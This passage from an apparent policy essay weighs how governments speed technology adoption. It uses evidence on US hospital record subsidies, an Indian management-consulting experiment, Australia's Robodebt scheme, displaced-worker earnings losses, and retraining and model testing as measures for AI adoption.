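Annual growth rose by 11 points in the eligible hospitals and by about 3 in the others, so the payments seem to have added almost 8 points a year. This estimate assumes that growth would have risen by similar amounts in both groups without the payments, but general hospitals might have sped up more than psychiatric ones anyway.

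David Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (2015). By their measure, 48% of independent hospitals had already adopted the records in 2008, and 77% had by 2011. They estimated that the 2011 share would have been 67% without the payments. If every adopter receives the same amount, the formula above gives a cost per additional adopter of 7.7 times the subsidy (77 ÷ 10). Their own estimate was $48 million per additional hospital. They calculated that hospitals would have reached 77% by 2013 without the law, so on these figures the law brought adoption forward by about two years.

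Whether two years were worth that much depends on what the records did for patients. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature* (2018), by Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, followed American hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and counted how many functions their record systems had, such as ordering drugs electronically. Hospitals with more functions at the start had slightly higher death rates, by 0.11 percentage points per function. But the rate then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions, and by 0.21 points a year for each one added later. Hospitals that were improving for other reasons may also have bought better systems. If the link is causal, much of the benefit came from years of learning to use the systems, as it did in factories that installed electric motors.

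The effect on doctors' work was less favorable. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, found that the 57 American doctors it observed spent 27% of their working day with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Many did another hour or two of work at night. The study had no comparison from before electronic records, when doctors also had to write notes on paper, so it can't show how much of the burden the new systems created. But the AI transcription tools that now save some of Providence's doctors hours a day may partly be reducing work that the last wave of adoption added.

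Hospitals knew that electronic records existed, but buying and installing them was expensive. HITECH removed that obstacle, as it was designed to. Help to Grow offered far less money to owners who were often unsure what to buy. The comparison suggests that a government can raise adoption quickly if it pays enough and is willing to pay a great many hospitals or firms that would have adopted soon anyway.

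### Advice that raised output

In India, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested what happens when firms get know-how but no subsidy for technology. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) describes their experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, each with about 270 employees. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at a randomly chosen group of plants, helping managers adopt 38 routine practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock.

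Productivity in the plants that got the full programme rose by 17% in the first year, relative to those that got only the diagnosis. Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, while the advice would have cost about $250,000 at market prices. Some owners had never heard of these practices and others hadn't believed they would be profitable, but they had not been waiting for better technology or struggling with the law. In a working-paper version of the study, the firms also began using computers more, because the new practices required them to collect and analyse data.

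About nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still clearly ahead of the others. Useful practices had spread between plants owned by the same firm, but hardly at all between firms. If AI know-how spreads the same way, a programme can't rely on a few exemplary firms to teach the rest.

The experiment was small, and because it concerned basic management, the 17% is not direct evidence about AI. Giving 100,000 firms the same advice, at $250,000 each, would cost $25 billion, and a firm with six employees could never earn back the $250,000. Scotland spends less than £1,000 on each business it helps, which might pay for one day of a consultant's time. Some form of advice priced between the two may be cheap enough for small firms and still change how they work. Governments could look for it by choosing at random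 which applicants to advise, as Bloom and colleagues did.

Governments that judge policies by the number of adopters may choose whatever produces the most users, even if another policy would raise output more. Suppose a ministry has £10 million. It could give £2,000 vouchers to 5,000 firms. If half would have bought the software anyway and the other half each raise output by £500 a year, the total gain is £1.25 million a year. Or it could spend £50,000 on advice for each of 200 firms that would otherwise have done nothing. The vouchers would produce far more adopters, but the advice would raise output more if each of the 200 firms gained more than £6,250 a year.

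### What haste can cost

Deadlines can lock adopters into poor systems. A hospital that wanted its full HITECH payments had to choose from the record systems on sale at the time, then move its data and retrain its staff. Many of those systems couldn't easily exchange records with one another. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, partly to stop vendors and hospitals from blocking the exchange of information. Switching AI models is usually easier than replacing a records system, but the six-month discounts of December 2026 could also lock in small firms. A shop that has moved its accounts may find it cheaper to pay the full price than to move them again.

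Errors in public services are harder to escape because people can't switch providers. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records case by case, but the automated system often just divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

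Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her income over the year made it look as if she had earned A$500 every fortnight and hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

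The system used simple arithmetic and no AI, so a better model might not have prevented the harm. Officials had removed the human check, applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people and left the victims to find the error. Officials could repeat these failures whenever they automate public decisions quickly. The UK government acknowledges in its roadmap for digital government that carelessly designed AI could create new barriers for disadvantaged people and reduce trust in public services. If officials are judged by how many offices use AI, they get no credit for refusing a bad system.

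Workers can also lose out when adoption moves faster than support for them. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, studied long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs around 1980. Five years later, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. A clerk who loses her job to an invoice tool may do better than they did, because she can look for office work elsewhere, or worse if other offices are buying the same tool.

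British ministers have promised that workers won't have to cope alone. Kendall announced £20 million for an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of businesses and unions, which will study how entry-level jobs are changing and how to redesign them. She also promised free summer courses for school leavers with few or no qualifications, with a guaranteed apprenticeship for those who finish. These measures are mostly for people starting work and offer little to a 50-year-old clerk. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that adequately compensating displaced workers would cost about $20,000 each, so £20 million would cover only roughly 1,300 people.

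### Measures that are useful at any pace

Whether some of these policies are good investments depends on how quickly developers release better models. A discount on today's software is worth less if a much better product is about to appear, and a deadline encourages firms to buy before it does. The value of training, testing and income support depends much less on the pace of releases.

If frontier development continued at its present pace, employees would soon have to relearn the details of particular products, which a slowdown would delay. But a clerk who can describe a process step by step and recognise a wrong answer could apply those skills to the next model too. Vendors' free courses may not be the best way to learn these skills.

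Retraining can also help people who have already lost their jobs. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied applicants to America's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. Some applications happened to go to more lenient investigators, so he could compare similar workers who were and weren't accepted. Over ten years, those who got retraining and income support earned about $50,000 more in total. Their annual earnings advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, perhaps because their new skills had become outdated or the others had caught up.

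Testing is useful whether a hospital gets a new model every few months or every few years. A hospital could assemble 500 past cases with known diagnoses, remove any clues a doctor would not have had at the time, and run each new model on them. This would shorten the delay before it could safely adopt a good one. If no new models appeared, the hospital would still learn whether its current one was safe to use. The European screening centres and the British assurance fund could pay for such tests, which also benefit a firm or hospital when they lead it to reject a bad product.

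An advantage of income support is that its cost depends on how many workers are displaced. A government that promises £15,000 to every worker displaced by AI pays nothing if AI displaces nobody, and £1.5 billion if it displaces 100,000 people, many of whom would otherwise struggle with the rent. But officials may not be able to tell whether AI, a recession or bad management caused a particular job loss. techUK notes that there is no causal evidence yet that AI is reducing entry-level hiring at scale in Britain. Supporting everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would be simpler but would cost more.
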